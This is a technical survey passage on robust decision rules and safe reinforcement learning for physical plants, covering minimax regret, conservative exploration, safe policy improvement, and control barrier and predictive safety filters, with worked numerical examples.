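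Lutz and colleagues compared the methods on 13 instances of six kinds of problem, giving each run five minutes on a laptop. The table shows the worst regret on six of the instances.

| Problem | States | Models | Mixed-integer program | Value iteration with n = 3 | KAPS | Did KAPS prove its answer optimal? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power management | 18 | 6 | 5.92 | 5.92 | 5.92 | Yes, in under 1 second |
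| Maintenance, large | 501 | 18 | 59.9 | 59.9 | 59.9 | Yes, in 9 seconds |
| Disaster rescue | 32 | 12 | 0.56 | 0.57 | 0.34 | Yes, in 1 second |
| Disaster rescue, large | 100 | 20 | 9.28 | 1.18 | 1.06 | No |
| Frozen lake, 6 × 6 | 36 | 5 | 0.69 | 0.91 | 0.70 | No |
| Taxi | 501 | 6 | 21.3 | 38.9 | 12.5 | Yes, in 197 seconds |

KAPS had the lowest regret, alone or tied, on 11 of the 13 instances and came within 0.01 of the mixed-integer program on the other two. It proved its answer optimal on nine instances, compared with three for the program. On the power management problem and all three maintenance problems, testing each model's best policy gave the same regret in about a second or less, so the search added only the proof of optimality. The comparison used memoryless versions of every method, which removes the advantage Rigter and colleagues had found in giving policies limited memory.

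### Preparing two policies instead of one

KAPS can also prepare a small set of policies, and the operators pick one when they learn the true model shortly before the run. To build the set, KAPS searches over ways to divide the models into groups and finds one policy for each group.

In the three-model example, using the bold policy for models A and B and the cautious policy for C reduces the worst regret to zero. This also satisfies the limit that ruled out bold as the only policy, because bold never runs in model C. On every benchmark in the experiments by Lutz and colleagues, the step from one policy to two reduced regret the most. It eliminated regret on the power management problem and on the smallest frozen lake problem, where a walker crosses slippery ice with holes whose locations are uncertain. With two policies, KAPS solved maintenance problems with up to 501 states, or up to 100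 models, in about 100 seconds or less.

These results assume that the operators identify the model correctly. If they mistake C for A, they install the bold policy and overheat the vessel. The assumption is reasonable for the underwater glider, whose 12 models are hourly forecasts of the ocean current, because the starting time is unknown during planning but known at launch. It is less reasonable for a heat exchanger if nobody can measure the fouling before start-up. Each extra policy also adds to the cost of approval.

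### Regret against a controller that knows the disturbances

For a linear plant with a known model, designers can apply the same two rules to the disturbances. The counterpart of maximin is H∞ control, which minimizes the worst-case cost over all disturbance sequences of a given energy, meaning the sum of their squares. Regret-optimal control minimizes the largest gap to a clairvoyant controller that knows the whole disturbance sequence in advance. (H2 control, the other classical design, minimizes the average cost.)

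Suppose the one-variable plant starts on target and the controller must send its command u before a single disturbance w arrives. The deviation afterwards is u + w, and the cost is u² + (u + w)². The clairvoyant controller sends u = −w/2, which gives a cost of w²/2. Without a forecast, the best command is u = 0, which gives a cost of w². The regret is therefore w²/2, or half the disturbance energy.

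Longer runs have a bound of the same form. Didier, Sieber and Zeilinger (2022), in *A System Level Approach to Regret Optimal Control*, show that regret is at most a constant times the energy of the initial state and the disturbances that actually occur. The designer does not need to know that energy in advance, and the bound is small when the initial state and disturbances are small.

Didier et al. and Martin et al. compute the controller by optimizing the plant's response to disturbances. Under linear control, every state and command is a weighted sum of the initial state and past disturbances, and the plant's equations impose linear conditions on the weights. The clairvoyant controller's cost is a fixed quadratic function of the disturbances, so, for a plant that starts on target, the regret has the form wᵀΔw, where w is the vector of disturbances and the matrix Δ depends on the weights.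 The worst regret per unit of disturbance energy is the largest eigenvalue of Δ. Minimizing it is a semidefinite program, a type of convex problem for which solvers can find the global optimum. The resulting weights determine the controller.

Knowing more about the disturbances tightens the regret bound. Didier and colleagues simulated a mass on a spring with a damper for 100 steps, with disturbances of size at most 1 and therefore a total energy of at most 100. The energy limit alone would allow a single disturbance of size 10. Limiting the disturbance at each step rules this out, and doing so cut the bound from 4,178 to 2,955. Under a constant disturbance, the resulting controller had a total cost of 9,755, compared with 10,925 for H∞ control, 13,068 for H2 control and 7,218 for the clairvoyant controller.

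When disturbances have a fixed size, their total energy grows in proportion to time, and so does the regret bound. The average regret per step need not shrink, because the controller cannot learn future disturbances from experience.

### Adding limits to the linear problem

The controller with the bound of 2,955 did not enforce any limits, and under the same constant push the position exceeded 25. Didier and colleagues' second design keeps the position below 25 and the command within ±15 for every disturbance in the assumed set.

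The one-variable plant shows how such limits enter the calculation. Under the command u = −k·x, the deviation is

x(t+1) = w(t) + (a − k)·w(t−1) + (a − k)²·w(t−2) + …

If each disturbance is at most 1 degree, the largest possible deviation is the sum of the absolute weights, which approaches 1/(1 − |a − k|). With a = 1.4, the sum approaches 2 degrees for k = 0.9 and 10 degrees for k = 0.5. Keeping the deviation within 5 degrees therefore requires k to be between 0.6 and 2.2. A cap on the sum of absolute weights is a convex condition, so the designer can add it to the semidefinite program.

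As the previous section mentioned, there may be no single best clairvoyant controller once limits apply. For example, suppose one command u must counter two disturbances, w₁ and w₂, each at most 1 in size, and the cost is u² + (u + w₁ + w₂)². Without limits, u = −0.5·w₁ − 0.5·w₂ minimizes the cost for every pair of disturbances. If the command must stay within ±0.5, this rule breaks the limit when both disturbances equal 1, because it gives u = −1. The rule u = −0.5·w₁ obeys the limit and minimizes the cost whenever w₂ = 0, and u = −0.5·w₂ does the same whenever w₁ = 0. No linear rule within the limit minimizes the cost in both cases.

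An even split, u = −0.25·w₁ − 0.25·w₂, has the lowest worst-case cost for a given disturbance energy. If w₁ and w₂ are uncorrelated and w₁ has nine times the variance of w₂, u = −0.45·w₁ − 0.05·w₂ has the lowest average cost. A nonlinear clairvoyant controller would avoid this conflict by computing the command without the limit and then clipping it to ±0.5. However, the semidefinite program of Martin and colleagues needs a linear benchmark to keep the regret quadratic in the disturbances.

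### Sampling uncertain plants

*Regret Optimal Control for Uncertain Stochastic Systems* extends this approach to plants with unknown parameters. The clairvoyant controller is now given both the plant and the disturbances. Its commands depend on the plant, so designers cannot compute the benchmark without the parameters. The method therefore draws N plants at random, computes the benchmark for each, and finds a single policy that minimizes the worst regret across them while satisfying the limits in each.

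With confidence 1 − β, the regret bound and the limits then hold for all but a fraction ε of the plants in the distribution that supplied the samples. A sufficient number of samples is

N ≥ (2/ε)·(d + ln(1/β)),

where d is the number of variables in the optimization. The method's test case was a mass on a spring with a damper, controlled for 20 steps, for which d = 381. With ε = 1% and β = one in a million, the formula requires about 79,000 sampled plants. A simpler controller, which responds in the same way to a disturbance whenever it arrives, has d = 39 and needs about 10,600. Its regret bound was at most 9% higher, and computing it took about a tenth of the time.

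The policy reacts to measured disturbances, such as the heat load on a building, so it needs sensors for them. The simulations varied the spring and the damper by up to 20% but imposed no limits, so they tested only the regret part of the guarantee.

The meaning of the guarantee also depends on what the distribution represents. If the samples are measured parameters from a production batch, ε is the fraction of units in that batch for which the guarantee may fail. Designers can also choose a distribution that reflects how much they care about each case, but then ε does not measure how likely a particular plant is to exceed its limits.

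### The case for each rule

Maximin guarantees a minimum return across the possible plant models. A guaranteed return of at least 50 is useful to an owner who needs a certain amount of cooling, whereas a regret of at most 15 still allows a very low return if even the best policy performs poorly on the true plant. Maximin also needs no benchmark, so including a policy like reckless cannot change the choice among the others.

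The worst-case objective is also easier to use on large problems. *Robust Adversarial Policy Optimization Under Dynamics Uncertainty* (Kim and Sreenath, 2026) uses it to train neural-network policies. The set of models contains every probability distribution within a distance ε of a simulator's predictions, measured by the Kullback-Leibler divergence. A larger ε makes the objective more pessimistic. Suppose the simulator predicts a return of 100 or 20 with equal probability, for an average of 60. With ε = 0.1, the worst distribution in the set raises the chance of the poor result to about 72%, and the value falls to about 42. As ε increases further, the value approaches 20. In Kim and Sreenath's tests, this method handled plants outside the training conditions better than earlier robust methods did.

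The main argument against maximin is that a single model in which every policy does badly can determine the choice. This happens in the three-policy example if we add a model D, in which a major fault leaves the cautious policy with a return of 10 and the other two with 9. Maximin now picks the cautious policy for a gain of one point in D, although its return in A is 50 lower than the bold policy's. The regrets in D are only 0, 1 and 1, so minimax regret still picks the middle policy.

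The simulations by Martin and colleagues show a similar effect for disturbances. On a stable plant, the safe H∞ controller had more than twice the control cost of the safe regret-minimizing controller under seven of nine types of disturbance, including constant, stepped and sine-wave ones. Under the disturbance with the worst total cost, the regret-minimizing controller's cost was 7.7% higher. The two controllers were closer on an unstable plant, where the H∞ controller's cost was at most about 20% higher except under Gaussian disturbances, and the regret-minimizing controller's cost was 26.5% higher under the worst disturbance. In *Regret Optimal Control for Uncertain Stochastic Systems*, the regret-minimizing policy often did better even under the worst disturbance for the plant being tested, because the H∞ policy is optimal only for the worst combination of plant and disturbance, and most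 plants are not the one in that combination.

Minimax regret has the opposite weakness, since one implausibly favourable model can determine its choice. If the bold controller returned 300 in some model where the others returned 100, the others would have a regret of 200 there, and minimax regret would pick the bold controller. Neither rule accounts for how likely each model is.

If a return below some floor would be a failure, the designers can treat the floor as a limit and exclude policies whose return might fall below it. When they enforce the limits separately, minimax regret is usually the better way to choose among the remaining policies, provided they can compute it and defend both the benchmark and the most favourable models.

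### When the set leaves out the true plant

Switching between maximin and minimax regret does not protect against a missing model. Suppose the engineers considered only models A and B, but the true plant is C. Both rules select bold, which has a guaranteed return of 80 and a guaranteed regret of zero across A and B. On the real plant, bold returns 20, has a regret of 30 and, in the version of the example with a limit, overheats the vessel.

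Even if the engineers have the right range of parameters, a finite sample can miss the worst case because the worst model may lie between the sampled ones, as Kim and Sreenath note. Rigter and colleagues checked for this by computing policies from 12 or 15 models and testing them on 100 new ones. Their method kept its advantage on the rescue and medical problems, but there was more overlap between methods on the glider problem. The new rescue and medical models came from the same random procedure as the originals, while the new glider models were interpolations between the forecasts, with 2% noise added to the currents. The tests therefore cover gaps between the known models, but not a current unlike any in the forecasts.

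Surrounding a simulator with a set of distributions closes such gaps, but the set may still exclude the real plant. If the set contains every distribution within a Kullback-Leibler divergence ε of the simulator, it excludes any plant that can do something to which the simulator gives zero probability, because the divergence is then infinite. For example, if the simulator has no model of a stuck valve, no finite ε adds one to the set.

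Appel and Kosoy (*Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*, 2025) argue that any exact model of a physical environment would be far too large for a controller to use, so it is usually unrealistic to assume that the true plant is among the candidate models. They propose deliberately incomplete models that give a set of probability distributions for each action. Any distribution in the set may apply, and it may change each time, even in response to the controller's past behaviour. A household robot could use such a model to make precise predictions about the objects it moves and only broad ones about the people around it.

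Regret then requires a different benchmark, and Appel and Kosoy use the model's maximin value, the highest average return that a controller can guarantee under that model. If a model specifies only that the bold controller returns between 20 and 100 and the cautious one between 45 and 55, the benchmark is 45. Widening the ranges makes the model more likely to include the true plant, but it can also lower the benchmark. If the cautious controller's range were 25 to 75 instead, the benchmark would fall to 25, and a controller that averaged 25 would have no regret.

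## Limiting losses against an existing controller

Many plants already have a working controller, though it may not perform very well. Conservative exploration uses this controller as a baseline and requires that, at every point during learning, the learner's total reward stay above a fraction 1 − α of what the baseline would have received.

Suppose the baseline's reward is 100 per episode and α = 0.05, so the learner must average at least 95. Each baseline episode adds 5 to a budget, and an episode with zero reward uses 95. Forty baseline episodes add 200, enough for two zero-reward episodes. The total reward after these 42 episodes is 4,000, which is 10 above the 3,990 that the constraint requires.

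The loss that a percentage allows depends on where the reward scale has its zero. The reward for the chillers described earlier was minus the energy used, so a baseline that uses 100 kilowatt-hours gets a reward of −100. Requiring 95% of that reward would set the minimum at −95, and the learner would have to beat the baseline from the start. If the designer adds 1,000 to every reward, the baseline gets 900, and a 5% loss allows 45 extra kilowatt-hours. Stating the permitted loss in physical units avoids both problems.

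### Conservative bandits

The simplest version is a bandit problem, in which each action has an unknown average reward and no effect on later rounds. An operator who picks a setting for a production line each shift faces roughly this problem, if one shift's setting does not affect the next. *Conservative Bandits* (Wu, Shariff and colleagues, 2016) analysed two ways to meet the constraint.

The first, BudgetFirst, runs the baseline until the savings cover the worst total loss that an ordinary bandit algorithm could incur over the whole planned run. If that loss is 1,000 and the baseline earns 0.5 a round, then with α = 0.05 each round saves 0.05 × 0.5 = 0.025, and exploration starts after 40,000 rounds.

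Conservative UCB explores as soon as its constraint on total reward allows. It keeps a confidence interval for each action's average reward and proposes the action with the highest upper end. It then computes a pessimistic total, in which the proposed round and every earlier exploratory round count at the lower end of their action's interval. If this total meets the constraint, the algorithm plays the proposed action, and otherwise it plays the baseline. Suppose the constraint requires an average of at least 95 per shift, and 12 baseline shifts at 100 each have built up a surplus of 60. A new setting averages somewhere between 40 and 130. A trial would reduce the surplus by at most 95 − 40 = 55, so the algorithm tries the setting. If the result narrows the interval to between 70 and 120, the first trial now counts as a reduction of 25, which leaves a surplus of 35, enough for a second trial.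 Once the lower end passes 95, further trials add to the surplus.

Without the constraint, the worst-case regret over n rounds with K alternatives grows roughly as √(Kn). If μ is the baseline's average reward, BudgetFirst can multiply this regret by about 1/(αμ), which is 40 in the example above. Conservative UCB instead adds a term proportional to K/(αμ), up to a logarithmic factor. Wu and colleagues prove that no algorithm can avoid an added term of this size in the worst case, even if the constraint applies only at the end of the run. *Conservative Contextual Linear Bandits* (Kazerouni, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues, 2016) extends the method to rewards that depend linearly on known features of the action and the situation, with an added regret term that does not grow with the length of the run.

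In practice, much of the extra regret comes from loose estimates of the budget rather than from the constraint itself. In a simulation in *Improved Algorithms for Conservative Exploration in Bandits* (Garcelon, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues, 2020), a learner given the exact value of its budget had almost the same regret as one with no constraint. The paper's practical algorithm tightens the estimate by using the rewards it has received, minus an allowance for luck. When its first choice fails the constraint check, it looks for another promising action that passes before returning to the baseline.

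These tests require an absolute measure of the learner's accumulated reward, but sometimes an operator can say only which of two runs went better. Deb, Ghavamzadeh and Banerjee (2026), in *Conservative Dueling Bandits*, show that with only such comparisons, the test used by Kazerouni and colleagues can make regret grow in proportion to time, even if the baseline's value is known exactly. Their algorithm measures each option by its probability of beating the best one available.

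### Actions with delayed effects

In a bandit problem, returning to the baseline starts rebuilding the budget at once. In a physical plant, the baseline has to start from whatever state the learner leaves, so the budget can keep falling after the switch. For example, an exploratory policy might drain a cooling plant's chilled-water tank. The baseline normally earns a reward of 100 an hour, but with the tank empty it earns 60 in the first hour and 80 in the second. If the requirement is 95 an hour, those two hours reduce the budget by a further 50, and the baseline needs ten normal hours to restore that amount.

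Garcelon, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning*, first had to decide which rewards to compare. Using the rewards actually received would be too strict, because even the best policy can fall behind through bad luck. Long-run averages would ignore losses like those from the empty tank. An expectation over every way the learning might have gone is impossible to estimate from a single run. They therefore take the sequence of policies that the learner actually chose and require, with high probability, that for every t

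E[r(1) + … + r(t) | chosen policies] ≥ (1 − α)·E[r(1) + … + r(t) | baseline throughout].

Their algorithm, CUCRL2, works on a plant that runs continuously. It divides time into periods and keeps one policy throughout each period:

1. From all the data so far, including data from baseline periods, it builds a confidence set of plant models.
2. It finds the policy with the highest long-run average reward under the most favourable model in the set.
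3. It evaluates that policy again under the least favourable model, which gives a pessimistic average g and a range s for the temporary gains and losses that depend on the starting state.
4. It adds up T·g − s for every period so far and for the proposed one, where T is the period's length. Since the next period's length is not known in advance, the algorithm caps it at one step more than the last.
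5. If the total is at least (1 − α) times an upper estimate of the baseline's reward, it runs the new policy. Otherwise it runs the baseline for the period.

Subtracting s accounts for the delayed effects, but it can take many steps to offset. In an inventory problem that Garcelon and colleagues simulated, the baseline earned 0.565 per step on average, the best policy earned 0.603, and s for the baseline was 0.651. At α = 0.05, the baseline needs about 23 steps to accumulate a margin of that size. Over 70,000 steps the algorithm never broke the constraint, whereas the same learner without the safety test broke it often in the first 15,000 steps.

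The regret after T steps is of order √T, the same as without the constraint. The number of steps that use the baseline can also grow as √T, whereas it stays bounded in the linear bandit problem. If the plant restarts after every episode, the number of baseline episodes grows only logarithmically, because a bad state in one episode does not carry over to the next.

CUCRL2 needs a model with finitely many states, which suits few plants. *Conservative Exploration for Policy Optimization via Off-Policy Policy Evaluation* (Daoudi, Formoso and colleagues, 2023) estimates a new policy's reward without a model by weighting past episodes according to how much more or less likely the new policy is to produce them than the old one. These weights can become extreme. If the new policy is 10% more likely than the old one to take each of 50 recorded actions, that episode gets a weight of about 117. Daoudi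 and colleagues cap the weights, which introduces some bias, and their guarantee requires the policies to remain similar enough for the reweighting to work.

### A constraint on every episode

A cumulative reward constraint, like a cumulative cost budget, lets good episodes offset very bad ones. Xu, Ma and colleagues (2021), in *Uniformly Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning*, object to this when each episode is one patient's treatment, and they give each episode its own exploration budget. The learner explores until it has used half of this budget, then switches to a baseline that is recomputed from all the data after each episode. This rule alone would always use the budget early in the episode, so on a batch reactor the learner would experiment during heating and never learn about cooling. Their algorithm therefore records the state in which exploration stopped and resumes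 exploring when a later episode reaches that state.

Li, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Near-optimal Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning under Episode-wise Constraints*, require every episode's expected reward to be at most κ below the baseline's. Their algorithm, StepMix, follows the baseline for the first h steps of an episode and an optimistic policy afterwards. It picks the smallest h for which a pessimistic estimate of the combined policy's value meets the requirement, so exploration starts near the end of the episode and moves earlier as the estimates improve. Suppose the expected reward must be at least 95, and the pessimistic estimate is 97 with six baseline steps and 90 with five. StepMix then follows the baseline for five steps and uses the optimistic policy at the sixth with probability 2/7, which brings the pessimistic estimate to exactly 95.

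The table compares the regret bounds that Li and colleagues list, without constants or logarithmic factors. H is the number of steps per episode, S the number of states, A the number of actions, K the number of episodes and Δ the gap between the best policy and the baseline.

| Constraint | Regret bound |
|---|---|
| None | √(H³SAK) |
| Cumulative, loss of κ per episode on average | √(H³SAK) + H³SA·Δ/(κ(κ + Δ)) |
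| Every episode, earlier method (DOPE) | (1/κ)·√(H⁶S²AK) |
| Every episode, StepMix | √(H³SAK) + H³S²A + H³SA·Δ·(1/κ² + S/κ) |

With StepMix, as with the cumulative constraint, the term that caution adds to the regret bound does not grow with the number of episodes. However, StepMix's term rises faster as the permitted loss κ shrinks. When κ is very small, halving it roughly doubles the added term under the cumulative constraint but quadruples it for StepMix.

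Even this constraint applies to expected reward. Li and colleagues' second algorithm, EpsMix, chooses randomly between the baseline and the optimistic policy before each episode. If the baseline's pessimistic value is 100 and the optimistic policy's is 0, EpsMix may choose the optimistic policy 5% of the time. In the worst case, about one episode in 20 then earns nothing, about as often as the cumulative budget allows.

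### Learning from the baseline's logs

An owner with years of records may prefer not to experiment on the plant. Safe policy improvement uses those records to find a policy that, with high probability, falls short of the baseline by at most a small tolerance. One approach maximizes the worst-case improvement on the baseline across all plausible models. This is minimax regret with the baseline as the benchmark, and it is NP-hard.

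*Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping* (Laroche, Trichelair and Tachet des Combes, 2017) proposes a simpler rule, called SPIBB. When the logs contain too few examples of an action in a state, the new policy takes that action with the same probability as the baseline. Suppose the threshold is 20 examples, and in 100 visits to a state the baseline chose low cooling 60 times, medium 35 times and full 5 times, in line with its probabilities. The new policy keeps full cooling at 5% and assigns the other 95% to low or medium, whichever has the higher estimated value. A variant also lets the new policy lower the probability of a rare action, but not raise it. This variant has no theoretical guarantee, although it was even safer in the paper's experiments. On a reactor, it could remove emergency cooling after a few poor results.

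The guarantee requires a lot of data. For 25 states, 4 actions, γ = 0.95 and returns of at most 1, the standard bound for learning from logs requires about 8 million examples of every action in every state to limit the loss to 0.1 with 95% confidence. The bound for SPIBB requires at least as many examples, but only of the actions whose probabilities SPIBB changes. In practice, engineers would have to tune the threshold by experiment. Across 100,000 random data sets, SPIBB outperformed competing methods both on average and in the worst runs.

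Later work relaxed two of the rule's restrictions. *Safe Policy Improvement with Soft Baseline Bootstrapping* (Nadjahi, Laroche and Tachet des Combes, 2019) replaced the threshold with a limit on policy change that tightens as uncertainty grows, which gave better policies and kept a guarantee. *Safe Policy Improvement with an Estimated Baseline Policy* (Simão, Laroche and Tachet des Combes, 2019) estimated the baseline from the logs when it was unknown, with little loss of performance. Neither change makes up for missing data, so if the old controller always took the same action in a given state, as the chillers' rule-based controller did, SPIBB returns the old controller.

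Conservative value estimation works on the predicted value Q(s, a) of taking action a in state s. A learner that picks the action with the highest prediction tends to pick one whose value it has overestimated, and logs contain no later trial to correct the mistake. *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020) counters this by making the estimates deliberately low. Its training objective, as *A Conservative Approach for Few-Shot Transfer in Off-Dynamics Reinforcement Learning* (2023) writes it, adds to the usual prediction error a multiple of

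log Σ exp Q(s, a) − average Q(s, a) over the logged actions,

where the sum runs over all actions and the result is averaged over the logged states. Suppose the logs contain only the first of two actions, with a predicted value of 10. If the prediction for the second is 12, the penalty is 2.13. It falls to 0.69 if that prediction drops to 10, and to 0.13 if it drops to 8. Training therefore pushes down the values of actions missing from the logs, while the prediction error keeps the values of logged actions close to the data.

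The penalty can be so strong that it makes good actions look bad. Kim and Oh (2026), in *Peng's Q(λ) for Conservative Value Estimation in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, reduce this pessimism by using rewards from several consecutive logged steps, so the estimates depend more on what the old controller achieved. They prove that the resulting policy performs at least as well as the old controller, and their method clearly outperformed single-step methods on a standard set of simulated tasks.

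A baseline for learning on the plant can also come from logged records. Li and colleagues show that StepMix keeps its guarantee with such a baseline if there are enough records. The number needed grows as 1/κ², where κ is the permitted loss, so halving κ requires four times as many.

### When a lost episode damages the plant

The main objection to all these methods is that average reward does not measure physical safety. One of the two episodes that the 40 baseline episodes allowed could burst the vessel, and it would count the same in the budget as an episode in which the plant stood idle. The budget also accumulates, reaching 1,825 after a year of daily baseline episodes, which is enough for 19 consecutive days with zero reward.

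Constraining the expected reward of every episode prevents this accumulation but does not prevent damage to the plant. A policy that earns 100 with probability 96% and otherwise destroys the plant and earns nothing has an expected reward of 96, so it meets a requirement of 95 in each episode. The plant has a 98% chance of being destroyed within 100 episodes. Even if a burst vessel has a reward of −10,000, a permitted expected loss of 5 per episode allows about one burst in 2,000 episodes.

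The proofs assume that the plant can always recover. Garcelon and colleagues assume that every policy eventually takes the plant from any state to any other, which is false if the plant can break. Xu and colleagues make a similar assumption, and also assume that no single exploratory action can use more than half of an episode's budget. The episodic methods assume that the plant resets before each episode. These assumptions are reasonable when exploration only wastes energy, but not when it could burst a vessel.

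Defenders of baseline comparisons can argue that physical limits belong in a separate requirement. Daoudi and colleagues make this distinction, noting that safety constraints may be unrelated to the reward. On a plant, a safety filter with a fallback controller could enforce the limits on every action, while the baseline comparison would limit the reward lost during learning. This argument is sound if the limits hold throughout learning. The learner must also evaluate its policies with the filter in place, because each intervention changes the reward.

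With the limits handled separately, a baseline comparison is the right requirement for losses that are recoverable and add up over time, such as extra energy use, lost throughput or product that can be reworked. A cumulative constraint is enough for an owner who can afford a 5% higher energy bill over a season. If each batch goes to a different customer, a constraint on every episode is more appropriate, though it still limits only the expected result.

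The owner must also know how the baseline would have performed under the same conditions, which nobody can observe while the learner is in charge. Suppose a chiller plant that normally draws 100 kilowatts draws 130 under the learner during a hot week. The learner is ahead if the old controller would have drawn 135, but if it would have drawn 120, the learner has exceeded a 5% allowance, which permits at most 126. Kazerouni and colleagues let the baseline's expected reward vary with conditions and argue that historical data usually give a good estimate of it. That argument is weaker for weather that is rare in the plant's records, or after its heat exchangers have fouled.

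## Blocking unsafe actions at run time

A safety filter checks each command from the learned policy before the plant receives it, and replaces any command that could take the plant to a state from which no controller could guarantee keeping it within its limits. The filter can therefore stop a single bad command from bursting a vessel, which a bound on lost reward cannot do. The learned policy can be any neural network, because the safety argument depends only on the filter.

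### Safe sets

A plant can be within its limits but unable to stay there, like a car travelling at 100 kilometres an hour one metre from a wall. The safe set therefore contains only the states from which allowed actions can keep the plant within its limits indefinitely.

Take the one-variable plant, x(t+1) = a·x(t) + u(t) + w(t), with a limit of |x| ≤ 3. Suppose the engineers know that a lies between 0.9 and 1.3, disturbances are at most 0.5 in size, and the command must stay between −1 and 1. When x is positive, the worst case is a = 1.3 and w = 0.5. Full cooling, u = −1, then gives

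x(t+1) = 1.3·x(t) − 0.5,

which is no larger than x(t) only if x(t) ≤ 5/3. The same calculation applies to negative x, so the safe set is |x| ≤ 5/3, little more than half the permitted range. From x = 2, the deviation can keep growing under full cooling and cross the limit on the sixth step.

At x = 1.5, the next deviation can be as large as 1.95 + u + 0.5. Keeping it within 5/3 requires u to be at most about −0.78, so the allowed commands run from −1 to −0.78. If the policy proposes 0, a filter that changes commands as little as possible sends −0.78. Checking only that the next state is within the limit would not be enough. With u = 0, the next deviation is at most 2.45, which is within the limit, but three steps of full cooling from there could give 2.69, 2.99 and then 3.39, which is over the limit.

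Better knowledge of the plant enlarges the safe set. If data narrow a to between 0.9 and 1.1, full cooling at x = 3 brings the next deviation to 2.8 or less, so the whole range |x| ≤ 3 is safe. At x = 1.5, the filter then allows any command from −1 to 0.85, so it passes the proposed command of 0 unchanged.

For plants with several variables, Hamilton-Jacobi reachability computes the safe set on a grid of states by working backwards from the forbidden ones. With 100 grid points per variable, six variables need a trillion points. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) puts the practical limit at about six variables. Most filters therefore use a smaller safe set that is easier to find.

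### Control barrier functions

A control barrier function h assigns each state a margin, which is positive inside a safe region, zero on its boundary and negative outside. The filter limits how fast the margin may shrink:

h(x(t+1)) ≥ (1 − α)·h(x(t)), with α between 0 and 1.

From the commands that satisfy this condition, the filter picks the one closest to the proposal. If the next state depends linearly on the command, this choice is often a quadratic program, which a small computer can solve at every step.

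For the one-variable plant, h(x) = 5/3 − |x| works. With α = 1, it gives the filter described above. A smaller α slows the plant down earlier. At x = 1, the largest allowed command is −0.13 for α = 1 and −0.47 for α = 0.5. If α is too small, the condition can fail even at the target. With α = 0.2, the condition allows the margin at x = 0 to fall by at most 0.33 in one step, but a disturbance can reduce it by 0.5 whatever the command.

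The function h has to describe a region that the actuators can keep the plant inside, and finding one is the hard part of the method. The limit itself, h(x) = 3 − |x|, does not describe such a region. At x = 2.9, full cooling could still leave the plant at 3.27, so no command satisfies the condition.

*CAPSULE* (Narava, Verma and colleagues, 2026) replaces the known plant model with an ensemble of neural networks trained on logs. Its filter subtracts a multiple of the predicted standard deviation from the predicted next state before checking the barrier. This greatly reduced violations in simulated robot tasks. However, the standard deviation is the average of the networks' noise estimates and leaves out the disagreement between networks, so the margin may be too small in states the logs do not cover.

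### Predictive filters

A predictive filter does without a formula for the safe set. It looks for a complete plan that starts close to the proposed command and ends somewhere safe. Gronauer, Haider and colleagues (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning with Ensemble Model Predictive Safety Certification*, describe the standard procedure:

1. Measure the state and take the policy's proposed command.
2. Search for a sequence of N commands whose first member is as close as possible to the proposal.
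3. Require every predicted state to obey the limits, and the last one to lie in a terminal set, a small region where a known controller can hold the plant indefinitely.
4. Send the first command, then repeat the search at the next step.

In the one-variable plant, |x| ≤ 0.9 can serve as the terminal set. There the command u = −1.1·x keeps the next deviation to at most 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.5 = 0.68. In the worst case, full cooling returns the plant to this set within three steps from 1.32, six from 1.51 and ten from 1.61. A longer plan covers more of the true safe set, which ends at 1.67, but takes longer to compute.

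Uncertainty widens the range of possible states as the filter predicts further ahead. Even if a is known to be 1.3, a fixed sequence of commands leaves an error of up to 0.5 after one step, 1.15 after two and 2.0 after three. The filter can instead plan with feedback, which subtracts the difference between the actual and planned states (actual minus planned) from each planned command. The error then never exceeds 0.71, so the actual state stays within a band around the plan, which engineers call a tube. Because the correction can be as large as 0.71 in either direction, the plan itself can use only commands between −0.29 and 0.29.

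Gronauer and colleagues computed one tube for each network in an ensemble and required every tube to stay within the limits. Their method needs logs from a safe controller but no plant model. It caused far fewer violations than the other learning methods they tested, but eliminated them only when they added a rough plant model.

A predictive filter can also keep the plant safe but prevent it from completing its task. Jun and Joa (2026), in *Predictive Safety Filter for Multi-Modal Learned Policies*, simulated a car with four possible parking places. The policy proposed a route to each, weighted by how strongly it favoured that route. A conventional filter followed only the most favoured route. When a wall blocked that side, the car never reached a parking place in 50 scenarios; in one of them, it stopped near the wall and stayed there. Jun and Joa's filter treats the four routes as a single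 probability distribution and looks for the most probable trajectory that obeys the limits, so it can move to another route without a switching rule. With a two-second planning horizon, it was tested in 100 scenarios, half of them with the wall, and parked the car in 99 without any collisions in the full set.

Their optimization has no terminal set, so it does not guarantee that a plan will exist at the next step. The missing guarantee is harmless for the simulated car, which can stop within a tenth of a second. On a heavy vehicle or a reactor, a plan that is safe for two seconds could end in a state from which no safe plan exists.

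### Shields with a fallback controller

A shield makes a simpler choice, between the proposed command and the fallback controller's. It predicts the plant's path if the proposed command were applied once and the fallback controller then took over. If the predicted path stays within the plant's limits and reaches a region where the fallback controller can keep it, the shield passes the command; otherwise the fallback controller acts. At x = 1.5, a fallback that applies full cooling sends −1, whereas a minimal correction would send −0.78.

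Goodall uses a Gaussian process to make these predictions while learning the plant. At each future step, the process gives an ellipsoid of likely states. All the ellipsoids must lie within the limits, and the last must lie inside a region where the fallback controller can keep the plant. The guarantee requires a linear fallback controller and its region to be supplied in advance, well-calibrated uncertainty estimates, and distributions close enough to Gaussian for the ellipsoids to be accurate.

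In ten simulated tasks, with five training runs each, the shielded controllers had no violations at the end of training. On seven tasks, they had the highest average return among equally safe methods. Violations did occur early in training, before the Gaussian process was well calibrated, so early training on a real plant would need some other protection. Another weakness is that the shield intervened at every step on a hopping robot with 11 state variables, so the robot's perfect safety record was due entirely to the fallback controller.

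A better fallback controller leaves the policy more room. Yun, Li and Azizan (2026), in *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning*, therefore train one, in two phases:

1. Engineers prove that a linear controller can hold the plant in a small region around an equilibrium. Reinforcement learning then trains a second controller to reach that region from as many states as possible. A run that arrives safely in N steps scores βᴺ, with β below 1, and any other run scores 0.
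2. The system simulates this fallback from the current state and uses the smallest margin along the predicted path as a control barrier function. The task policy trains with the resulting filter as its last layer, so the learning algorithm can calculate how each correction changes the reward.

The learned fallback can be used without proving anything about it, because any state from which it fails to bring the plant back in simulation falls outside the certified region.

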